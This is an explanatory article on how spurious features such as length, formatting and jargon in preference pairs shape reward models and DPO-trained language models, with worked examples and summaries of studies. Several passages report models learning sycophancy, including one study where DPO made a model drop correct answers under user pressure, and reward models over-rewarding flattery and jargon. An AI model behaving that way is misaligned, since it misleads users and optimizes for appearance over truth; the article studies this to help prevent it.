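# When the Spurious Feature Is the Strongest Signal in Preference Data

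## What does a preference pair teach a model?

Preference data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers of language models collect hundreds of thousands of these pairs. They use them late in training, when a model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to teach it a quality that nobody knows how to express as a formula. This quality, called the target property, might be truthfulness, helpfulness, or some blend that the developer has described in a long document for annotators.

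In well-collected data, the chosen response has more of the target property than the rejected one. This difference is the intended contrast. The two responses will also differ in length, layout, tone and many other ways, which are incidental contrasts. Training on pairs works as planned only if the intended contrast outweighs the incidental ones, and developers usually assume it does. That assumption is worth checking, because a model that has learned the wrong contrast can look well trained until someone gives it prompts on which the two contrasts would lead to different behavior.

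### From a comparison to a trained model

Comparisons are popular because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can produce a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To collect comparisons, developers give a prompt to one or more models and sample responses. Sampling means drawing text at random from a model's own probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. An annotator then picks the better response. Some interfaces ask for degrees of preference (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but developers usually reduce the answer to a single bit before training. The "chosen" response is therefore the one judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong or both right.

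Preference pairs are often made without human judges. Another language model can judge which response is better, and in mathematics a script can check the answers and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

The classic next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

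P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives each response an even chance of being preferred, and a margin of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is −log σ(margin), which depends on the scores only through the margin. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A model can therefore learn from a pair only through the differences between its two responses.

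The developer can now optimize for the reward model's score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more probable. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the text within the range where the scores are still reliable. Best-of-N sampling requires no further training. The system samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

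In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show formally that both procedures shift weight towards high-scoring responses. They conclude that this shift can amplify a bias in the score but cannot create one. The amplification can be large. Suppose one response in ten opens with a compliment, and the reward model scores every such response above all the others. With N = 16, the winner opens with a compliment whenever at least one of the sixteen does, which happens about 81% of the time.

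Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement-learning objective with its drift penalty, whose best solution has a known form, and solve that form for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward comes out as

β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The prompt-only term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the developer trains the language model on the pairs directly. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected text, and it does so most forcefully on pairs that the implied reward still puts in the wrong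 order. The pipeline is shorter, but the evidence is the same: a pile of differences, each with a sign.

### One bit, many explanations

In an invented preference pair, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. One response is "Great question! Boil it for **ten to twelve minutes**, then put it in cold water so the yolk doesn't turn grey." The other is "Four minutes." The annotator chooses the first, presumably because four minutes leaves the yolk runny.

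The training data doesn't include the presumed reason for the preference. The first response is correct, but it is also longer, opens with a compliment, uses bold type, gives a range where the other gives a single number, and adds a tip. A rule that favours any one of these features predicts the label correctly. Suppose a toy reward model adds w_c points for a correct answer and w_l points for a long one, so the margin on this pair is w_c + w_l. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give a margin of 2, an 88% predicted probability that the first response is preferred, and the same loss, so this pair doesn't favour rewarding only correctness over rewarding only length.

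Other pairs can separate correctness from length, such as one in which the correct answer is the shorter one. If the dataset has few of those, little stops the weight on length from growing, though how much it grows also depends on how large and consistent the differences in correctness and length are.

Annotators sometimes write down their reasons, as they did for part of Community Alignment, a dataset of value-related conversations, but the standard losses do not use them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used these notes to check features that they had extracted automatically from the responses. They also observe that a reward model can accurately predict which response wins without showing why it won. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists the factors that a single score has to combine: honesty, tone, format, length and taste,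 plus the annotator's culture and the interface.

The problem predates today's chatbots. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies it systematically in agents that learn a reward from comparisons. Distractor features with no causal role made the agents more likely to learn the wrong reward, as did noise in the preferences. Optimizing such a reward then produced behaviour that scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one.

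People expect a model to learn the intended contrast partly because it often seems to. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) come close to stating this assumption when they propose that the difference in quality within a pair is enough to drive learning, even if neither response is better than what the model can already write. They used model size as a crude proxy for quality, taking the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a sibling half its size, without a judge. Across eleven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a strong open model whose preference data had relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as judge.

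By contrast, in another experiment from the same paper, Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the labels were reversed, the figure fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. More headings were the goal in this toy setting, so the result counts as a success. But DPO has no input that specifies which contrast the developer intended, so the update would have been the same if the extra heading had been an accident. The experiment shows that a small, consistent difference can be enough to change a model's behavior dramatically, but it doesn't test whether headings would outweigh quality if the two conflicted.

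Developers have a practical reason to use pairs whose responses differ greatly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, calls high contrast between the two responses critical for gains from DPO. But widening the difference in quality will probably widen other differences too, such as length. In much of the Olmo 3 data, the chosen response was the longer one, and the developers added length control.

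### When a feature counts as spurious

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but should not decide how the model behaves. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with an invariance assumption, which states that human preferences stay the same when the spurious feature changes and the features that make a response good are held fixed. In the egg example, the first response would still be better without "Great question!", but not if it said "four" instead of "ten to twelve".

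The assumption is often false as a description of what annotators do, because some of them like the compliment. Moya and colleagues recognize this, and call a feature spurious because its correlation with the labels should not govern the model's behavior in use, whether or not the feature influenced the annotator. It is therefore safer to read the test as being about the preference annotators should have, given the target property, which means considering whether a careful judge of that property would change the verdict.

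It follows that no feature is spurious by nature. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lower case. The developer samples the chosen response with that instruction and the rejected one without it, and a script can check the result. Letter case, about as superficial as a feature can be, is here the whole point. (Even such tidy recipes leak. When Lambert built a similar pair of goldfish poems, one under a constraint on first letters and one free, the free poem also turned out to be the worse poem.)

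Length and formatting are harder to classify as spurious because they sometimes help. The tip about cold water makes the egg answer longer, but it may also be useful to a cook. Whether formatting matters depends on the target property. It is clearly irrelevant to truthfulness, but a numbered list may contribute to helpfulness by making steps easier to follow.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response rewritten to differ in one feature and as little else as possible. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. For list formatting, people mostly preferred the version with the list, as the reward models did. The four models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate of the five features tested.

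Lists may still be a spurious feature. Readers can like a layout without learning more from it, and the prompts for this feature were single-sentence questions, which suit lists better than requests for an argument or a letter of condolence do. Length or formatting can be treated as spurious to the extent that it keeps raising the score after it has stopped helping the reader. That point varies from prompt to prompt, and no dataset marks it.

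### Three routes to influence

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps: someone supplies a prompt, something generates two responses, and someone or something labels them. A spurious feature can enter when the pairs are built, when they are labeled, or when a model is trained on them. Each case needs a different fix. Better instructions for annotators, for example, don't help with pairs that no annotator saw.

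Annotators may simply reward the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models train on. Where only one response had list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. These were natural pairs, so some of those responses may have won on content. Preferences also vary between groups. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while the annotators behind two other widely used datasets mark them down. Lambert adds that labelling instructions usually don't mention habits such as rewarding flattery.

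The second route is the way responses are generated, which determines what incidental differences exist between them, regardless of annotators' tastes. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instruction. PRISM sampled responses from 21 different models, and these differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had a single model produce four answers with diverse values, which led to differences in content and much less variation in style.

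Trouble starts when the construction ties such a difference to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyse the recipe in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let p_c and p_r be the shares of their responses that show some stylistic feature. Someone who looks at that feature alone, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two responses, will identify the chosen one with accuracy

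½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bullets alone picks the chosen answer 75% of the time, whether or not bullets have anything to do with quality. Curci and colleagues want this figure to be 50% for every spurious feature. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change it. Drawing on many models can lower it, because a model that uses bullets often then writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. If better models also tend to use more bullets, the figure stays somewhat above 50%.

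They tested the recipe on a 1-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family. The original preference data, from many generators and a model judge, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Style cannot explain the whole difference, because the original data also used a judge. But for most of the models they tried, adding generators without a judge recovered part of the loss.

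Olmo 3 itself is a starker case. Its developers built about half of its DPO pairs by this recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the DPO stage made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to drop a correct answer under user pressure, raising the rate from 12% to 32%, although the pairs contained no overt examples of this behavior. The model that wrote the chosen responses was far more prone to it than the model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on the fixed-pair data alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on the same data with the labels reversed produced 0.6%.

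The third route is for the model to rely on a feature more than the labels warrant. Jargon is the clearest example. In the Skywork sample, when only one response was heavy with technical terms, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, only slightly above chance. Yet on counterfactual pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models trained on the Skywork data chose differently from the human majority more than half the time, and they chose the jargon-heavy response far more often than people did. Averaged over all five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, the presence of the feature had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

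Some of that gap may come from the test, because the rewriting exaggerates and isolates each feature. This makes the feature easier for a person to notice and dislike than it would be in ordinary text, and the rewritten responses may be unlike those the reward model was trained on. But reinforcement learning and best-of-N select for unusually high-scoring text, so how a reward model scores exaggerated responses matters in practice.

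## What makes one difference between responses a stronger signal than another?

A feature's influence on a trained model depends on its frequency (how often the two responses in a pair differ in it), its reliability (how consistently the label follows it when they do) and its availability (how easily the model can represent it). The phrase "correlated with the label" doesn't distinguish frequency from reliability, although they have different effects. Frequency mostly determines how fast a model learns a feature, while reliability determines how much weight the feature has by the end of training. Availability depends on the model as well as the data, so counting pairs isn't enough to measure it. It may partly explain why reward models favored jargon so much more than the labels warranted.

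### A thousand pairs

A hypothetical dataset, collected to teach correctness, contains 1,000 preference pairs. In 200 pairs, the responses differ only in correctness, and the annotators, who found the questions hard, chose the correct response 130 times (65%). In 700 pairs, the responses differ only in formatting, and the annotators chose the formatted one 560 times (80%). In the remaining 100 pairs, the responses differ in neither.

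A toy reward model like the one in the egg example gives w_c points for a correct answer and w_f points for a formatted one. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially gives every response an even chance and every pair pulls on the weights equally hard. A pair pulls w_c up if the chosen response is the correct one and down if the rejected response is. The net pull is therefore proportional to the mean difference between chosen and rejected responses:

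- correctness: (130 − 70) / 1,000 = 0.06
- formatting: (560 − 140) / 1,000 = 0.42

The first training step moves the formatting weight seven times as far as the correctness weight.

As a weight grows, the pairs that agree with it contribute less to the gradient and the pairs that contradict it contribute more. The weight stops growing when the model's predicted win rate matches the one in the data. For correctness, this means σ(w_c) = 0.65, which gives w_c = ln(130/70) = 0.62. For formatting, it gives w_f = ln(560/140) = 1.39. Each final weight depends on the proportion of pairs that agree with the feature, so the totals of 200 and 700 don't affect it.

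The fitted model gives 2.01 points to a correct formatted answer, 1.39 to a wrong formatted one, 0.62 to a correct plain one and 0 to a wrong plain one. A wrong formatted answer therefore leads a correct plain one by 0.77 points and is predicted to beat it 68% of the time. The data contains no pairs of this kind, but the model still ranks the two answers because its scores rank every response against every other.

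This model gives correctness a positive weight, so it scores the correct answer higher when two answers have the same formatting, and best-of-N will select a correct formatted answer if the sample contains one. The model goes wrong only when the two features conflict, and ordinary validation data contains few of these cases. On new pairs drawn in the same proportions, with ties broken at random, the fitted model picks the chosen response 74% of the time. With a correctness weight of zero, it would still do so 71% of the time.

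In a version of the example with different counts, the annotators choose the correct response in 160 of the 200 correctness pairs and the formatted response in 490 of the 700 formatting pairs.

| Feature | Pairs that differ in it | Response with the feature chosen | Mean difference (first push) | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original counts | 200 | 130 (65%) | 0.06 | 0.62 |
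| Formatting, original counts | 700 | 560 (80%) | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| Correctness, changed counts | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| Formatting, changed counts | 700 | 490 (70%) | 0.28 | 0.85 |

With the changed counts, the first update still favors formatting by more than two to one, but the fitted weights favor correctness. If training runs long enough, a correct plain answer now beats a wrong formatted one 63% of the time. When each step uses the whole dataset and a step size of 1, formatting has the larger weight for a little over twenty steps before correctness overtakes it. A developer who stopped after ten steps would therefore get a model that gives formatting more weight than correctness, even though training longer on the same data would reverse that order.

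### When features overlap

In real data, a single pair usually differs in many features at once. Moya and colleagues worked out what DPO learns in that case for a log-linear policy, a simplified language model in which the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). Here φ is a list of features and θ is the list of their weights. Some of the features make up quality and the others are spurious. For each pair, Δφ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and θ̃ is how far the weights have moved from those of the starting model. The DPO margin is then β θ̃·Δφ, and the gradient of the loss for one pair is

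−β · (1 − σ(β θ̃·Δφ)) · Δφ.

At the start of training, θ̃ is zero, so the factor in brackets is ½ and the average gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ is the mean of Δφ. In the worked example, the two entries of μ are 0.06 and 0.42.

To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small, which lets them replace 1 − σ(z) with the straight line ½ − z/4. The average gradient becomes

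−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σ θ̃, where Σ is the mean of Δφ Δφᵀ.

The diagonal of the matrix Σ records how often and how much each feature differs within pairs. The entries off the diagonal record how far two features differ together. Training settles where the gradient is zero, which is where

Σ θ̃ = (2/β) μ.

In the worked example no pair differs in both features, so Σ has only its diagonal entries, 0.2 and 0.7. With β = 1 the equation gives weights of 2 × 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.42 / 0.7 = 1.2. Dividing by how often each feature differs removes frequency from the result. The exact weights were 0.62 and 1.39, so the approximation is good for the weak feature and too low for the strong one. Moya and colleagues put the error of the straight line below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. A model trained until it separates its pairs confidently will have margins outside that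 range, where the equation predicts the direction of the weights more reliably than their size.

With one quality feature and one spurious feature, the equation can be solved by hand. The weight on the spurious feature is

θ̃_s = (2/β) · (a·μ_s − k·μ_c) / (a·b − k²),

where μ_c and μ_s are the mean differences in quality and in the spurious feature, a and b are their mean squared differences, and k is the mean product of the two differences. The term with μ_s is the mean bias: chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The term with k is what Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, because a link between the two features lets weight that belongs to quality end up on the spurious feature. Their theorem states that if either μ_s or k is nonzero, the spurious feature generically gets a nonzero weight.

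"Generically" excludes data in which the two terms cancel exactly, and one such case matters in practice. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, 250 pair a better answer that is formatted with a worse one that is plain, 250 differ only in quality, 250 differ only in formatting, and 250 differ in neither. The annotators ignore formatting. They choose the better answer 70% of the time and choose at random when quality is equal. The formatted answer then wins 300 times out of 500, 175 when it is also better and 125 when quality is equal. Both μ_s and k are nonzero, but the fitted weight on formatting is exactly zero because the weight on quality already accounts for the formatted answers' entire advantage.

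So a link between formatting and quality makes a model reward formatting only if something else also goes wrong. The annotators may like formatting for its own sake, or the way the pairs were built may tie it to the label, as in the recipe with two fixed models. The model may also be worse than the annotators at telling good answers from bad ones. A model that can't represent quality at all can use only formatting to predict the annotators' choices, so its weight on formatting becomes ln(300/200) = 0.41, even if the annotators never cared about formatting.

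The example also complicates Curci and colleagues' target that no spurious feature should predict the label better than chance. A 50% win rate is neutral only for a feature unrelated to quality. In the example, the formatted answer wins 60% of the time, which does no harm. If the annotators disliked formatting just enough to bring that figure down to 50%, the equation would give formatting a weight of −0.53, and the model would penalize it.

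An average over the whole dataset can hide a strong signal too. Curci and colleagues point out that stylistic habits are often specific to one kind of prompt, such as the boxed final answers common in mathematics, and that opposite tendencies can cancel out in the average. Suppose bullet points win 80% of the time in answers about code and 20% of the time in letters. With equal numbers of each, bullet points look uninformative overall. But a language model can easily tell a request for code from a request for a letter, so it can learn to use bullet points in one and avoid them in the other.

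### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

Neither μ nor Σ depends on the size of the dataset, because both are averages over the process that produces the pairs. A larger sample only makes their estimates more precise. With the original counts, the standard errors of the correctness and formatting weights are about 0.15 and 0.09. A hundred times as many pairs in the same proportions would cut these errors to 0.015 and 0.009, but the weights would still be 0.62 and 1.39, wrongly ranking formatting above correctness.

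Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much worse a trained model does in use than the best model of the same kind. The bound is made up of an estimation term and a shift term. Apart from a small contribution from regularization, the estimation term shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term doesn't depend on the number of pairs. If the quality features behave the same way in training and in use, the shift term comes from the weight on spurious features combined with the change in how those features relate to good responses.

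A model that rewards formatting will do well as long as formatted answers remain the preferred ones. But using the model to train or select responses can break that relation. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N will favor wrong formatted answers over correct plain ones wherever the two compete, and the resulting responses won't have the same mix of formatting and correctness as the original pairs.

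Moya and colleagues tested the prediction outside the log-linear setting. They mixed quality features and spurious features with a random nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on the result with DPO. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better response only about 25% of the time, and adding training data did not improve this. They also trained a language model on synthetic comparisons between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality during training. The model's accuracy was 92% on pairs like those it had trained on, 74% when the spurious correlation was absent, and 64% when it was reversed. Spurious features therefore outweighed quality in the small network, which fell far below chance under reversal,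 but usually not in the hotel model, which stayed above 50%. Both experiments strictly separated quality from spurious features by design, which isn't possible with real preference data.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for simulated robots that learn a reward from comparisons. As the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, standard methods improved slightly and then stalled. The paper attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the methods' reliance on spurious features.

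The fitted weights don't depend on how often responses differ in a feature, but that frequency still affects how much a spurious feature matters across a dataset. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), measures reliance by the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin. For a single feature that is either present or absent, this is the squared weight times the share of pairs that differ in it. With the changed counts of the worked example, formatting scores 0.85² × 0.7 = 0.50 and correctness scores 1.39² × 0.2 = 0.38. The model would favor correctness when the two conflict directly, but formatting would still account for more of the variation in its scores because responses differ in formatting much more often.

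### Features that are easy to learn

So far the model has received each feature as a number, but a real language model has to compute its features from text, and some are much easier to compute than others. Bullet points are visible in the text itself, whereas checking a date takes knowledge and checking a sum takes several steps. Formatting is therefore probably easier to compute than correctness, at least usually.

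Suppose the toy model represents correctness at a tenth of the strength of formatting. Each training step then changes the correctness weight a tenth as much, and each unit of that weight changes the score a tenth as much, so correctness enters the score a hundred times more slowly. With the changed counts, correctness would take more than 2,300 steps to overtake formatting. The final scores are the same as before, because the correctness weight can grow ten times as large to compensate. But training may end before then, since developers typically make only one or two passes through the data to avoid overfitting.

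*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) studied this effect of availability on learning speed in an actual language model. The experiments used statements that fit or contradict a persona, such as agreeableness or belief in Buddhism, with 500 of each kind per persona. The prompt asked the model whether it would say the statement, and DPO trained it to answer yes or no. For each persona, Im and Li measured preference distinguishability, which is the distance between the model's average internal representation of statements it should answer yes to and its average for those it should answer no to.

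They proved that when DPO trains only the model's last layer, the change in the weights after a given number of steps is at most proportional to this distance. This upper bound rules out fast learning of behaviors that are hard to distinguish, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning of the easy ones. Another theorem gives a minimum rate of improvement if the statements on each side cluster tightly enough. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas. Of the five personas they compared, the model learned belief in Buddhism fastest and belief in average utilitarianism slowest. The pattern held when they trained all the model's parameters, and again on Mistral-7B.

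When several behaviors are trained together, Im and Li show that the first update is proportional to the average of the behaviors' mean differences. These mean differences are the same quantity as the 0.06 and 0.42 in the worked example, but measured in the model's internal representation, so they include availability. A behavior whose difference is small, or points away from the others, makes little early progress. When they trained on two personas at once, one described as "risk seeking" and the other as pretending to want to help humans, the loss for the more distinguishable persona fell much faster. For two personas with similar priority, the losses fell together.

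The setup is narrow. Every choice was between "Yes" and "No", so distinguishability describes how the prompts differ, and the experiments never tested two competing features of a response. They also measured how fast the loss fell, not which feature the trained model would follow when two conflict. The study is good evidence that DPO learns some things sooner than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. It doesn't show whether the easier feature also ends up with more weight, and most of the evidence on that question comes from classifiers.

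Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, constructed data in which they could set reliability and availability separately. Every example had a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it in the input. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut when the two features are correlated. When the shortcut was 85% reliable and amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and with enough amplification they could rely on it more than on the more reliable core feature. In an image version, the two features were the colors of a circle and a square, and a standard vision network relied too heavily on the larger shape's color even when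 the smaller shape's color predicted the label better.

Linear models in the same study had almost none of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding more layers made it worse. The equation Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ describes a model that is linear in its features, so if the result carries over to preference training, a real network will often give an easy spurious feature more weight than the equation predicts.

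Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates an extreme form of it. Every feature in its datasets predicted the label perfectly, and the networks could learn the complex features to 100% accuracy when no simpler one was available. When all the features were available, networks of several architectures relied on the simplest one alone, and their answers didn't change when the experimenters randomized the complex ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

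One mechanism behind it is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses for frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. In DPO, each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(margin). If a pair's chosen response is both correct and formatted, the pair initially updates both weights with a scale factor of 0.5. Once formatting alone gives the pair a margin of 1.39, the factor falls to 0.2, and at a margin of 3 it is below 0.05. The pair is still evidence that correctness matters, but the model already predicts its label, so training on it barely changes the correctness weight. This can't happen in the 1,000-pair example, because no pair there differs in both features.

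*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for classifiers trained with the same logistic loss. If two features are coupled and one is stronger, making it even stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, two classes, and two weakly coupled features. In an accompanying demonstration, shifting the points of a two-dimensional dataset slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes made the network ignore the second dimension, which it had used before. Longer training and the usual forms of regularization did not make the network use it again.

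Moya and colleagues caution that such theories concern labels for single examples and don't extend to pairwise comparisons. That caution is fair for full-scale language models, but in their own log-linear setting, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between responses, so the same starvation arithmetic applies.

The closest evidence from language models comes from Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. They estimated how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature by how quickly a simple classifier learned to recognize it from the model's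 representations. Then they varied the share of training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target, since only those prompts showed that the spurious feature was the wrong one to follow.

The harder the target was to detect, the more of these counterexamples the model needed before it stopped being misled by the spurious feature. It needed none for the easiest target. For three harder ones, the share had to reach 1%, 5% and 50%, with the 50% needed for a task based on counting spaces. Prompts with the target feature alone gave mixed results, so a model could learn to ignore the spurious feature without learning to follow the target. These results come from GPT-2, a small, old model, with the features in the prompts and a reward from a sentiment classifier instead of preference pairs. Still, the range suggests that no fixed proportion of counterexamples will be enough for every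 target.

Availability and reliability aren't fully independent either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in pictures of birds and found that the shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the true label. Training can also change availability. Im and Li found that DPO pushed the representations of the two kinds of statement further apart, and that the DPO-trained model learned the reversed labels faster than the original model did.

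### Spurious patterns in 10% and 90% of the data

If a spurious feature's strength depended mainly on how much of the data contains it, raising that share from 10% to 90% should do obvious damage. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) tested this on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine training sets that covered arithmetic, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. It compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good responses, and with KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad.

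Some of the spurious patterns were small additions. In one document task, for example, the correct answers contained a date and the incorrect ones didn't. Others narrowed the data, such as an arithmetic set in which every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. These are accuracies averaged over the three model sizes:

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
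| Arithmetic, certain common words in correct answers | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic, answers only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents, a date in correct answers | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents, "no answer" always chosen | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

The only collapse came from the document set in which the chosen response was always "no answer", and SFT suffered most from it. The added words and dates made almost no difference to any method. (Two of the three instruction tasks say little either way, because accuracy was close to zero in most conditions.)

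These results don't show that models are safe from frequent spurious features. Shuieh and colleagues scored whether the answer was right, and a model that had learned to insert needless dates could still answer correctly. In the date and word tasks, the chosen response was also the correct one, so the spurious feature never favored a wrong answer during training, and the accuracy test didn't make the model choose between the feature and correctness. Similarly, the model in the worked example prefers a correct answer to a wrong one whenever their formatting is equal, however large the formatting weight is.

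The comparison between methods is also hard to interpret. SFT made three passes through the data while DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times DPO's. Some of DPO's stability may come from having changed the models less. And if the date nearly always appears in the correct answer when only one response has it, then going from 10% to 90% mainly raises the feature's frequency. The 1,000-pair example suggests that this affects how fast a model learns the feature much more than the feature's final weight. A sharper test would hold frequency fixed, vary how often the date appears in the correct answer, and have the model choose between a wrong answer with a date and a correct one without.

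## How can we find out which features separate chosen from rejected responses?

The 1,000-pair example began with a known list of features, but real datasets don't come with one. A developer can measure features they already suspect, run an algorithm that proposes features, or change one feature of a response and check whether the verdict changes. The first two methods describe the dataset, while the third describes the person or model judging the rewritten text, so its results can differ from the others without either being wrong.

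### Measuring features named in advance

The simplest method is to list the suspected features, such as word count, number of list items and presence of an apology, and record how much the two responses in each pair differ on each feature. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these differences. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a hand-written list of features, so its coefficients mean the same thing as the weights in the worked examples.

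The regression can't find a feature that the analyst left out, and a missing feature also distorts the coefficients of the others. In the earlier example, where annotators ignored formatting but better answers tended to have it, leaving out quality raises the weight on formatting from zero to 0.41, so the analyst wrongly concludes that annotators like bullet points. Quality is also the feature most likely to be missing, since a developer who could measure it well automatically would have little need for preference pairs.

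Length causes a similar problem, because long responses contain more of nearly everything. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for groups of pairs where a feature separates chosen from rejected responses especially well. It warns that some features may be more common in chosen responses merely because those responses are longer. It therefore compares the difference between chosen and rejected responses within a group to the difference in the rest of the data, instead of to zero. This also helps with features that are more common in chosen responses for one kind of prompt and in rejected responses for another.

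A more common remedy is to add the difference in word count to the regression, which then in effect compares responses of equal length. But if annotators like worked examples, and worked examples make responses longer, the regression may attribute some of their appeal to length.

### Having a language model propose the features

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the list of features. In constitutional AI, an AI judge compares responses using a set of written principles. The inverse method starts with finished comparisons and looks for principles that would reproduce them.

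A language model reads one labeled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, either picking the response that the rule favors or marking the rule as irrelevant. The algorithm keeps a rule if these picks help reproduce the labels and the rule is relevant in at least 10% of pairs by default. The best few rules form the constitution.

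Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in the AlpacaEval dataset to check that a constitution reflects the data and not just the language model's own preferences. GPT-4o's judgments matched only 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, and 66% with one derived from 65 other reversed pairs.

They also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. In PRISM, a rule favoring overly long responses applied to 97% of pairs and matched the label in 58% of those. A rule favoring numbered lists applied to 18% of pairs and matched the label in 72% of those.

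These figures correspond to frequency and reliability. If each rule is treated as a single yes-or-no feature, length has more influence at the start of training (0.15 against 0.08), but numbered lists get about three times the final weight (0.92 against 0.31). By these measures, length is the most widespread bias in PRISM and numbered lists are the strongest. Neither calculation accounts for the overlap between length and lists.

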